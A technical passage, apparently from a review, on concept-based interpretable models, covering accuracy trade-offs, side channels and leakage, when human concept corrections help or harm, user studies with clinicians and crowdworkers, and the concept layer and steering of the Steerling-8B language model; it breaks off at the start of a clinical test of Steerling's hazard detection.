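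The best evidence that a concept model loses little accuracy comes from *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026). Its method builds the concept model from an opaque classifier, the teacher, and a large pool of sparse autoencoder features. Each round finds the images where the concept model differs most from the teacher and the regions that only the teacher relies on, then adds the feature that best accounts for the difference. With 145 features on average, the concept models came within 0.4 points of their teachers across six image sets. On news articles, a concept model with 94 features came within 0.2 points. Skin lesions were the hardest case: the model needed 135 features to reach 90% of its own final accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%.

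The method chooses features first and names them automatically afterwards, and nobody has yet verified the names. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, the concept model copies it. The small loss of accuracy therefore applies to a vocabulary that fits what the network already does, not to one that a builder chooses for a safety rule.

### Where the trade-off is a myth

In 2018, Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

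Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the claim to noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, the police may rearrest only one of two people with the same age and criminal record. Noise makes complicated models generalise worse, so modellers turn to simpler types. Many different models of these types then fit about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. A large set of good models is likely to include a simple one, and *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which such a model must exist. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that there is no trade-off "in many domains" and describes this as well established for tabular data.

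Other researchers' results on tables mostly support her, though they leave room for a small cost. Many of these comparisons use generalised additive models, which Gao and colleagues write as

F(x) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ)

An additive model gives each input xᵢ its own curve fᵢ, which a person can look at, and adds up the curves' values to make a prediction. The systematic review *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) found that neural networks had only a modest advantage on many tabular datasets, and that additive models were most competitive on small ones. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that also has terms for combinations of inputs. It ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on a large benchmark of tabular datasets, though not first.

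Image recognition is not noisy in this sense, because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, and Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate vision and language. Her claim is compatible with the accuracy gaps on birds and scenes because they concern different steps of the two-part design. The perception module produces a table of meaningful features, so a readable reasoner should lose little accuracy on noisy decisions such as a medical risk score. Exact tasks such as adding digits may need ordinary code instead of a linear formula, but code is readable too. The larger losses occur when the perception module turns pixels into the table. For example, if "scales" is missing from the table, no reasoner can tell the lizards from the salamanders.

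### Designs that buy accuracy back

A hybrid model adds unnamed units z to the concepts c, and the reasoner computes y = f(c, z). Espinosa Zarlenga trained one with 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed units. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a strict model. A reader can still see every concept value but can't tell what the 500 unnamed units represent or whether the answer depended on the concepts at all.

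Espinosa Zarlenga considers this loss acceptable. The training penalised wrong answers that the model gave after the concepts were set to their true values, and the resulting reasoner weighted the concepts much as the strict model did. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained from different starting points. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that when the set of concepts is incomplete, a strict model also gives only a partial explanation and is less accurate. But large weights on concepts don't show that the concepts decide the answer, because 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The extra 26 points of accuracy suggest that the unnamed units often outweigh the concepts.

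A residual model keeps the concepts' contribution separate from the side channel's. Marcou and colleagues describe a post-hoc version in which a readable formula scores each answer from the concepts, and an opaque predictor adds its own score. Suppose the concepts put "stop" two points ahead of "go", and the opaque predictor shifts the balance three points towards "go". The log then shows that the opaque predictor changed the answer to "go", though nobody can find out why.

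Concept embeddings hide the side channel inside the concepts. The perception module computes two lists of numbers for each concept i, one for "present" (zᵢ⁺) and one for "absent" (zᵢ⁻), and blends them according to the concept's probability pᵢ:

zᵢ = pᵢ zᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) zᵢ⁻

Both lists depend on the image and can contain anything that helps with the answer. A reader who sees "black wings: 0.9" can't know what else the reasoner received under that name. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept describes, the concept's probability fell by only 0.034 on average, hardly more than when they blurred a random part of the image. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, so a reader would have seen nearly the same concept value next to a different answer.

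In another design that Debot and Marra discuss, the side channel selects one of several learned logic rules for each image. People can read all the rules in advance and see which one the system applied, but not why the side channel selected it. If the choice is between "stop for pedestrians" and "never stop", the opaque side channel makes the important decision, which is whether to stop.

The residual stochastic model, which Marcou and colleagues introduced in October 2026, links the unnamed units to the concepts. In an ordinary hybrid model, the unnamed units stay the same when a person corrects a concept, even if they contain the same mistake. The new model predicts an average logit for every concept (μ_c) and every unnamed unit (μ_r), along with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how they vary together. If a person changes the concept logits to z_c, the averages of the unnamed units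 become

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

For example, if a concept has a predicted logit of −1 and a variance of 2, and its covariance with an unnamed unit is 0.5, correcting the concept's logit to 3 raises the unit's average by 0.5 / 2 × 4 = 1. The model then draws yes-or-no values for all concepts and units and passes them to a linear formula.

With 20 unnamed units, the model identified 68.2% of the birds using 22 concepts, up from 47.9% for the strict model, and 91.8% of the animals using nine concepts, up from 68.2%. A reader can see which units vary with which concepts in a given image, but not what any unit means. Six yes-or-no values are enough to distinguish 50 kinds of animal, so the 20 units could in principle identify the animal without the named concepts. The researchers concede that the covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of variables, and that corrections hardly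 affect the unnamed units if the covariances are weak. How well people can still correct any of these models depends on how the model was trained.

### Deciding whether to add one

A builder can start by training three predictors on the same examples: an opaque network on the raw input, a flexible predictor on the true concept values, and the intended readable reasoner on those same values. If the readable reasoner does worse than the flexible predictor, it is too simple. If the flexible predictor does worse than the opaque network, the concept set is incomplete. If neither is true but the finished system does worse, its perception module is mispredicting concepts. To estimate incompleteness in bits, the builder can reuse Makonnen and colleagues' method for measuring leakage, with the raw input in place of the predicted concepts and log losses in base 2. The concept labels have to describe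 individual inputs. For example, CUB's concepts look complete when all photographs of a species share the same labels, but very incomplete when each photograph is labeled separately.

If the concept set is incomplete, adding concepts may work as well as adding a side channel. Going from nine to 85 animal concepts raised the strict model's accuracy to 92.3%, slightly above the 91.8% that the residual stochastic model reached with nine. On birds, the strict model reached 69.6% when the set grew from 22 to 112 concepts, compared with 68.2% for the residual stochastic model with 22. Experts can look for missing concepts by comparing classes that have the same concept values, such as lizards and salamanders. Labelling takes little work if each label applies to a whole species, since 4,250 judgements (50 species × 85 concepts) cover every photograph in AwA2. A side channel is most attractive when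 concepts vary from image to image, and so take far more work to label, or when useful cues have no name.

The builder then has to measure how much of the decision depends on the named concepts. Saralajew and colleagues use the bypass gap, which is the system's accuracy minus the accuracy of a linear formula trained only on its displayed concept values. Their concept embedding model identified 76.9% of the birds and the formula identified 69.7%, a gap of 7.2 points. With labels for each photograph, the model identified 67.5% and the formula 52.2%, a gap of 15.3 points. Gaps of a few points are hard to interpret, because an ordinary concept bottleneck model without a side channel had a gap of 3.6 points.

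Debot and Marra instead count how often the answer stays the same when they switch the side channel off, by replacing its output with values that don't depend on the input. They call the result the Sidechannel Independence Score. If 600 of 1,000 answers stay the same, the score is 60%. The paper gives a margin of two points for this example, but its formula gives 4.3. A margin of two would take about 4,600 cases. The score can detect changes in individual answers even when overall accuracy stays the same. Neither measure detects leakage within the concept values, so a builder also needs the leakage tests.

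Heavy use of a side channel doesn't prove that the task requires one. Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy relied on the side channel even when the concepts were sufficient, so they added a training penalty for answers that change when it is turned off. On a task of judging whether a celebrity looks young, the best linear model was 84.75% accurate with the penalty and 84.94% without it. With the penalty, most of the formula's weight moved from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair.

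The last step is to compare the gain in accuracy with the loss of inspectability. With 85 animal concepts, the residual stochastic model gains only half a point over the strict one, which is hardly worth 20 unexplained numbers. With nine concepts it gains almost 24 points, which could reasonably justify using unexplained numbers in an app for identifying animals.

A safety rule needs more caution, because if unnamed numbers can lower the score for "stop", the rule doesn't guarantee that the car will stop whenever its module reports a pedestrian. One possible compromise is a residual model whose opaque part can raise the score for "stop" but never lower it. The car would then still stop whenever the named concepts require it, and might also stop for something that has no named concept, such as a fallen tree. But it would sometimes brake for reasons nobody can explain, and this braking can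 itself cause accidents.

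## Checking that human corrections help

The safety argument assumes that a system usually gives a better answer after a person corrects a wrong concept value. Some systems do worse after an accurate correction, especially if they rely on leakage or a side channel to make up for missing concepts. Researchers mostly study this by simulating an expert's corrections with dataset labels, though a few have tested it with people.

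### Intervention curves

An intervention curve plots a system's accuracy against the number of corrected concepts. To draw one, an evaluator corrects one concept in every test image, then another, until all the concepts are correct. The curve starts at the system's accuracy without help, which is about 48% for the strict model with 22 bird concepts. It could rise to about 85%, the accuracy that Marcou and colleagues' linear formula reached with the true concept values.

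A flat curve means the answers hardly depend on the displayed concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga found that with the 22 bird concepts, the curve did not rise for several leaky models, including a hybrid model with 500 unnamed units. Corrections helped when the same kinds of model had all 112 concepts, though some improved only slightly.

The shape of the curve also depends on which concepts people correct first. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) limits the number of corrections and starts with the concepts most likely to change the prediction. For example, if "stop" is two points ahead of "go", correcting a concept worth only half a point can't change the decision. Many published curves use a random order, so they may understate how much well-chosen corrections help.

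Because a curve shows averages, it can hide many right answers that corrections made wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that simulated corrections on CUB raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%. The corrections fixed 61% of the wrong answers but spoiled 10% of the right ones. The answers for about 830 photographs became right and those for about 440 became wrong, a net gain of 388. Evaluators should therefore count spoiled answers separately, especially where a new mistake could hurt someone.

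A correction can make a right answer wrong even if the reasoner is perfect and nothing leaks. Suppose an alarm should sound when exactly one of two warning lights is on. Only the left light is on, but the perception module reports only the right one. The two errors cancel out, and the alarm correctly sounds. If a person corrects only the left reading, the system registers both lights as on and the alarm stops. Correcting the right reading as well makes it sound again.

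Leakage adds another danger, because a correction can erase information the reasoner was using. If a score of 0.95 for "tops" encodes that the item is a pullover, overwriting it with 1 removes the only clue that distinguishes the pullover from a shirt. A side channel of unnamed units avoids this loss, but those units may no longer match the corrected concept.

### The case for harmless leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be harmless, or "benign", but only if it meets two conditions. For example, a system might estimate car repair costs from photographs. A scratch costs $100 to repair and a dent costs $1,000. Half the cars have a scratch and, independently, half have a dent. The system has one named concept, "scratch", and one unnamed unit, Z.

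The first condition, sufficiency, is that the unnamed units contain everything the input X says about the answer Y beyond the true concepts C:

I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Knowing whether the car has a scratch leaves one bit of uncertainty about the cost. The photograph resolves it by showing whether there is a dent, so sufficiency holds if the unnamed unit records this.

The second condition, localisation, is that the information about each concept is in that concept's own value:

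I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here C₋ᵢ stands for all the concepts except the i-th, and hats again mark predicted values. Localisation fails if the unnamed unit records the scratch as well as the dent. The reasoner could then use that unit for both and not use the named "scratch" value, so correcting that value might have no effect.

To encourage both conditions, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss computed with all concepts corrected. During training, the system replaces every predicted concept with its true value c, leaves the unnamed units z as they are, and measures how wrong the answer is:

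L_int = average of L_Y(f(c, z), y)

If L_Y is the usual log loss and the reasoner is flexible enough, the lowest value that L_int can reach is

H(Y | C, Z) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; Z | C)

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can lower this value only by raising I(Y; Z | C), which is what sufficiency requires. There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using a concept's corrected value is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere. The extra loss adds only about 10% to the training time of a concept embedding model.

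The hybrid model with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units, trained with L_int, identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the strict model. Its concept predictions were almost as accurate as the strict model's. It ranked an image with a concept above one without it 93.7% of the time, compared with 93.9% for the strict model. L_int also raised the average number of top-five weights that the two models shared for each species from 2.0 to 4.3. The hybrid's accuracy now rose as its concepts were corrected, and after several corrections it was higher than the strict model's accuracy with all 22 concepts corrected.

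L_int makes the reasoner respond to corrections, but a rising curve doesn't prove that a system's own concept values are reliable. Espinosa Zarlenga also trained an opaque network without penalising wrong concept values. Training with L_int replaced the outputs of 22 neurons with true concept values, and afterwards the network's answers improved when someone entered correct values there. Without corrections, those neurons ranked images correctly for their concepts only 81% of the time. The curve shows how a network uses the values people enter, so an evaluator still has to test the network's own values separately.

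Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that the two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, because the conditions describe what information reaches the reasoner, not how the reasoner uses it.

### Harm from partial corrections

Four months later, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, published *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026). They prove that accurate corrections can do unlimited harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

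Their construction works for the repair estimates if the unnamed unit combines the dent with the scratch instead of recording the dent alone. The unit is 1 when exactly one of "scratch" (as the module reports it) and "dent" is true, and 0 otherwise. The reasoner can then work out whether there is a dent, because there is one if exactly one of the scratch value and the unit is 1. But this works only with the scratch value that the module used to compute the unit.

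Suppose a car has a scratch and no dent, so the repair costs $100, and the module misses the scratch:

| | Scratch value | Unnamed unit | Dent inferred | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | No | $0 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | Yes | $1,100 |

The correction is accurate, yet it increases the error from $100 to $1,000. If the module gets the scratch wrong on 1% of cars, correcting those mistakes raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 1.00, with dollar amounts measured in hundreds. This happens even though localisation holds exactly and the unit is only 0.08 bits short of the one bit that sufficiency requires. In general, if the error rate is p and a dent costs b times as much as a scratch, correction adds (b² − 1)p to the mean squared error. Lowering p brings the system closer to sufficiency, but as long as p is above zero, a large enough b can make the harm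 arbitrarily large.

This objection applies more strongly to the two conditions than to the training method. L_int measures the error after correction, which is a hundred times higher in this example, so it would heavily penalise the code. The more practical objection is that people seldom correct every concept. L_int covers only the case where they have, but as in the warning lights example, a system can be right with no corrections and with all of them, yet wrong with only some.

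Verghese and colleagues therefore measure harm after every step. If R_S is the average loss on test images once someone has corrected the concepts in the set S, and R_∅ is the loss before any correction, the harm is

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

They made 80 sets of 50 concepts each from CUB's 312 attributes and trained hybrid models with 32 unnamed units on each set. Then they corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without L_int, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction sequences still passed through a harmful state. On average, the worst of these states in each model raised the loss by 0.0054.

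Their remedy is another loss, which penalises each harmful step. During training, the system picks a random set of corrected concepts, adds one more correction, and compares the task loss ℓ before and after:

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ_after − ℓ_before)

A step that helps or changes nothing adds no penalty. With both losses, the share of sequences with a harmful state fell to 51.4%, and the worst average harm fell to 0.0004. Accuracy was about 78% in all three versions. In simulations, L_mono alone was less effective than L_int at preventing harm once all concepts were correct, so the researchers recommend using the two together.

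The figure of 91.2% makes the harm sound worse than it is, because Verghese and colleagues count a state as harmful if it raises the average loss by more than a hundred-millionth. The worst typical rise, 0.0054, lowers the probability that the model assigns to the right species by about half a percent. But even correcting all 50 concepts hardly helped. One likely reason is that even the concepts' true values left 60% to 86% of the uncertainty about the species. Another is that these tests used CUB's noisy original labels for each photograph, so some "corrections" probably replaced a right value with a wrong one.

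Small average harm can also hide large harm to individual cases, as the 440 bird identifications that corrections spoiled show. The experiments show that harm increases as the concept set becomes less complete, which is also when builders are most tempted to add unnamed units. Training with L_mono used random orders of correction, so a doctor who always checks the same three concepts first might still encounter a harmful state that training rarely covered.

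Marcou and colleagues' model keeps its unnamed units from becoming outdated by adjusting them whenever someone corrects a related concept. *Measuring What Matters* describes another option, in which the person edits the input instead of the concept value. For example, if the module has missed some faint dots on a patient's skin, the person can darken them in the image and run the whole system again. This updates everything the reasoner receives, but it works only if the module then recognises the dots.

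### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

Human help should be most valuable when an input is unlike the training data, such as an x-ray that is noisy but still readable to a radiologist. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that corrections often work badly on such inputs if the model depends on leakage or a side channel, a problem they call leakage poisoning.

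The risk that a correction won't help is easiest to see in concept embedding models. When a person marks "bone spur" as present, the reasoner receives that concept's whole "present" list of numbers. The perception module computed that list from the noisy image, so it may contain numbers unlike any the reasoner was trained on. A strict model avoids this problem because a correction replaces the value with a 1 or 0. Once a person has corrected every concept in a strict model, nothing from the image reaches the reasoner.

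The researchers added black and white specks to CIFAR-10 photographs and corrected all 143 concepts. The strict model's accuracy was 89.3% on both clean and noisy images. The embedding model was slightly more accurate on clean images, at 90.6%, but reached only 75.3% on noisy ones.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose that, after corrections on any input, a system should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that sees only the corrected concepts. Their model, MixCEM, comes close to this standard. It represents each concept by one list of numbers that is the same for every image and a second list computed from the image. It multiplies the second list by 1 − H(p̂), where H(p̂) is the uncertainty, in bits, of the predicted concept probability p̂. At a probability of 0.99, the model keeps 92% of the image's contribution, at 0.9 it keeps 53%, and at 0.5 it keeps none. This is meant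 to make the model rely less on information outside the named concepts when an image is noisy, on the assumption that noisy images produce uncertain concept predictions.

On the animal photographs with nine concepts, noise reduced MixCEM's accuracy from 89% to 17%, and correcting all nine concepts raised it to 84%. The same corrections on clean images raised it to 98%. MixCEM usually met the minimum standard, though not on CIFAR-10, whose machine-made concept labels are unreliable. The method also depends on the module being uncertain when the input is strange. If the module is confidently wrong, most of the poisoned information gets through. If the noise also prevents the expert from recognising a concept, the expert can't correct it.

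### How many concepts people can check

All these simulations assume an expert who knows every true value and has time to enter it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how well people recognise concepts in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022). They recruited 125 crowdworkers and asked those who saw concept lists to mark which concepts appeared in photographs of places such as bedrooms.

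| Concepts to check | Present concepts recognised | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |

At the pace of the last row, checking all 112 bird concepts would take nearly three minutes per photograph. When asked how many concepts an explanation should use, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. However, participants had to fill in a blank list. Reviewing values a model has already entered may be faster, but it may also lead people to accept the model's mistakes.

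The concept lists barely helped people predict what the model would do. Given four possible answers, participants with eight concepts predicted the model's choice 64.8% of the time, and those with 32 concepts did so 63.6% of the time. Participants who saw only example images for each answer were right 60.0% of the time and needed just 11.6 seconds per photograph.

Short concept lists are easier to check but tend to be less complete. A builder who cuts a list from 112 concepts to 20 so that users can check it more easily may have to add a side channel to recover the lost accuracy, and the side channel makes harmful corrections more likely.

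### Whether people find and fix real errors

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave a concept bottleneck model to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs of skin conditions. The model displayed 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", with a slider for changing each one. It was right on 70% of the photographs.

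Only seven of the 12 experts changed any concept. Together they made 93 changes, on about 32 of the 120 cases, and 14 of these changed the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues class 48 of the 93 as error corrections and the rest as adjustments, such as moving a slider back and forth to see what happens. They infer this from how the slider moved, so the 48 were not necessarily right. Experts who intervened on a case changed an average of 2.5 concepts, so in practice the left end of the intervention curve, where few concepts are changed, matters far more than the right.

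In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Of the 52 who could change its concepts, 23 did. About two thirds of their changes were to a deliberately inaccurate model, which suggests that people intervene more when there is more to fix. Across the two studies, access to concepts made people agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Some of the added trust was misplaced because the model was wrong.

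Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran larger experiments and found more benefit. In the first, 363 people each judged whether ten emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model classified eight of the ten correctly and had six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request".

| Help from the model | Correct judgements |
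|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Its answer | 81% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% |

All three kinds of help improved accuracy, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. Concepts made a clearer difference on emails that the model got wrong. People who saw only the model's answer judged 55% of these correctly, compared with 68% for people who also saw fixed concepts. The concepts helped people reject bad answers, which the safety argument depends on. The evidence for this benefit is fairly weak, though, because the p-value was 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

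People mainly changed concepts that the model had got wrong, as the design intends. In the second experiment, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart, a less familiar task with concepts that are easier to see, such as "striped chest". From both experiments, Bogani and colleagues conclude that changeable concepts can make people more accurate than the model's answer alone does, if the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actually use the controls. The last condition needs some caution because people chose whether to change anything, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

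Bogani and colleagues also trained the reasoner independently, on true concept values, and gave it no side channel, so their results come from a kind of model in which accurate corrections are unlikely to make the answer worse. People using a hybrid or embedding model would have the same trouble spotting errors, and even their accurate corrections could make the model's answer worse.

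## Putting a concept layer in a language model

The systems described so far choose from a fixed list of answers, such as 200 bird species. A language model has to choose the next piece of a text, on any subject, from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens (words and parts of words), and a list of 112 concepts would be far too short for that. Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters from the developer Guide Labs, has 33,732 named concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it and argue that the capability lost by making a model interpretable doesn't increase as the model grows.

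Earlier language models of this kind were much smaller or covered narrower tasks. CB-LLM, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, combines named concepts with an unnamed path, much like the side channels in image models. Gao and colleagues explain that CB-LLM's training removes information about the named concepts from the unnamed path, to make the model rely on the named concepts. Some of its concepts were very broad, such as sport and business for news articles.

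Codebook Features (2024) replaced a small language model's internal states with combinations of entries from a learned codebook. People could often understand the entries, but nobody had chosen their meanings in advance. Backpack language models (2023) gave each word several "sense vectors", lists of numbers for its different meanings, and predicted the next word from a weighted sum of them. A person could inspect what each sense contributed, but an opaque network set the weights from the context. Steerling is similarly divided into an inspectable part and an opaque part.

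### From documents to named concepts

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts broad enough, so it built one from 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code. Software cut these into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 to 256 tokens. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags for its topic, purpose and tone, which produced 14 million different tags.

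To group tags that mean the same thing, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", the team next used software to sort the tags into 80,000 clusters. Mistral rated how well each cluster held together, and the team discarded about 17,000 of them. Mistral then named the rest, and the team repeatedly merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,600 concepts. The team added 126 labels from its own lists: about 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and eight for topics relevant to AI alignment.

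A much smaller model learned to assign these concepts to text and labelled the whole training collection, about 11 billion chunks with 1.2 trillion tokens. Its labels are fairly loose, averaging 2.94 on new chunks on a scale where 2 means weakly related and 3 means moderately present. Mistral, which had also proposed the tags, filtered the clusters and named them, gave these ratings. On small samples that both rated, people scored the labels about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did.

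Guide Labs also tested the names on people. Nine annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in a concept's chunks, and in 55% of their responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing where each came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 for names borrowed from similar concepts. Mistral's names therefore describe the clusters at least as well as human ones do. The study did not test whether Steerling detects a concept correctly in a particular text.

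### Splitting a prediction into concepts

Steerling starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in one at a time, in whatever order it is most confident about, before moving on to the next block. At each blank, 32 transformer layers turn the surrounding text into a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary language model would convert h directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

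h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the named concepts. Each concept i has a list of 4,096 numbers, Kᵢ, that is the same for every text, and a value kᵢ between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. Steerling multiplies each list by its value and adds up the results, so k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ. It computes û in the same way from 101,196 "unknown concepts", which had no labels or names during training. The remainder, ε, is what is left of h after subtracting k̂ and û.

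The last step is linear, so the score of a token y splits up in the same way:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Here W_y is the token's own list of weights. If the token "aspirin" gets a score of 10, a reader might learn that the concept "pain relief" contributed 3 points, unknown concepts 5 and the remainder 2. To keep such lists short, Steerling uses at most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts at each position.

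The parts always add up exactly, but only because the remainder is defined as h − k̂ − û. If Steerling failed to detect that the text was about pain relief, that concept would contribute nothing, the remainder would grow to 5 points, and "aspirin" would still score 10. The layer outputs the same 4,096 numbers it receives, so it isn't a bottleneck. In the terms used for image models, Steerling has two side channels, which together can carry anything the named concepts miss.

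Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder from a smaller model. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a remainder, so they kept the remainder. To make Steerling rely on its concepts anyway, they randomly switched off the remainder during training. They also replaced the predicted concepts with the labels at least half the time throughout the main training, then reduced these replacements to zero during a shorter second stage. Once the replacements stopped, Steerling trained only on its own concept values, which encourages leakage just as joint training does in an image model.

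The named concepts also overlap. There are about eight times as many of them as there are numbers in h, so their lists can't all be independent. Steerling's breakdown adds up exactly to k̂, but so would many other mixtures of concepts.

### Steering

An intervention on an image model overwrites a concept value, but Guide Labs steers Steerling earlier, inside the transformer. To make the text express a concept c, software adds that concept's direction e_c (its list Kc, scaled to length 1) to the internal state at every blank, in every layer from a chosen one upwards:

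h ← h + γe_c

The strength γ differs between concepts so that each can raise the score of its most strongly supported token by the same amount. To suppress a concept, the software subtracts the concept's direction and also lowers the scores of the tokens that the concept supports. It keeps other tokens' scores unchanged, because plain subtraction raises the scores of tokens that point away from the concept. When the researchers tried plain subtraction with a concept about publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely.

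Because the push happens before the concept layer, its effect depends on how the opaque layers respond. At first, for roughly a third of the concepts, no push of any strength raised the concept's value. Guide Labs then added a short phase that trained Steerling to respond to injected directions.

In a test with 72 random concepts, a language model rated each text from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and how well it read. Steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality before the extra training, and 1.25 and 1.06 after the full second stage of training. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt had scored 0.91 and 1.59 on the earlier version. Steering made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but the text read worse. On the researchers' combined measure, prompting the earlier version (1.156) and steering the later one (1.148) were practically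 equal.

### Whether the cost grows with scale

To measure how the concept layer affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without it and compared how quickly the loss on new text fell as they used more compute. Some were ordinary language models that write from left to right, and others filled in blocks as Steerling does. For the left-to-right models, ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 13% without the concept layer and 15% with it. For the block models, the figures were 11% and 15%.

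Loss falls faster as these models grow because the list of concepts is the same size in every model, so it burdens small models most. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a ten-million-parameter network, but only about 4% in Steerling. The faster fall doesn't mean that concepts help larger models to learn. The researchers conclude that the layer imposes a small, fixed burden, and their data show no sign that it grows with model size.

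The evidence covers a narrower range than the paper's summary suggests. The summary cites three orders of magnitude of compute, but the largest of the small models used only about 50 times as much as the smallest, which is less than two orders. Steerling itself used far more, but there is no matching model without a concept layer to compare it with. The trend from the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

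Comparisons with other developers' models are less precise. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, about 10% below, in relative terms, the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. It beat Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B but was 16 points behind OLMo 2. The gap was wider among models trained to follow instructions. Steerling averaged 33.6% on six tests, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of five similar models. These models differ in their training data as well as their compute, so neither gap measures how much the concept layer itself lowers scores. All of them were also old by late 2026, and nobody has shown how much such a layer would lower a leading model's scores.

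### What the interpretability metrics measure

The same study reports that interpretability improves with scale, on four metrics. The table gives Steerling's results before and after instruction training.

| Metric | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | How far the concept values are from the labels | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | How strongly the named part k̂ and the unknown part û are correlated | 1.55 | 2.86 |
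| Concept contribution (higher is better) | How much of the token scores comes from named and unknown concepts together | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Concept alignment (higher is better) | How well the tokens that a concept favours match its name, from 1 to 5 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

All four metrics tended to improve with compute in the small models, though individual models varied a lot. The improvement means different things for different metrics. The concept loss, for example, looks tiny because it averages over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. The labelling model assigned about 8.3 concepts per chunk in its test. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, p = 8.3/33,732, would have a loss of about p(1 + ln(1/p)), or 0.0023. A loss of 0.002 is therefore weak evidence that Steerling detects the right concepts.

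Concept contribution comes closest to measuring how much of a prediction people can read, but it counts named and unknown concepts together. The remainder accounts for about 12% of the total before instruction training and 11% after it. The metric would be the same whether the rest came mostly from named concepts or mostly from unknown ones. In the small model without a remainder, concept contribution was 100% by definition, even though that model still used unknown concepts.

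The metric also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If named concepts add 5 points to a token's score, unknown concepts subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the concept contribution is 10/11, or 91%. But the token's final score is 1, the same as it would be from the remainder alone.

Concept alignment checks whether a concept favours related words, such as "paperback" for a concept about publishing. This check is useful, but a concept can pass it and still switch on in the wrong texts. A better test for safety would measure how often the model correctly marks each concept as present or absent in texts that people have labelled, as researchers do for image models.

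### A clinical test of corrections

In March 2026, five months before Guide Labs' paper, Basu, Patel and colleagues tested whether editing Steerling's concepts could correct dangerous mistakes (*Interpretability without actionability*). They gave Steerling 400 short patient cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Physicians judged 144 of the cases hazardous, and Steerling detected 51 of these, or 35%.

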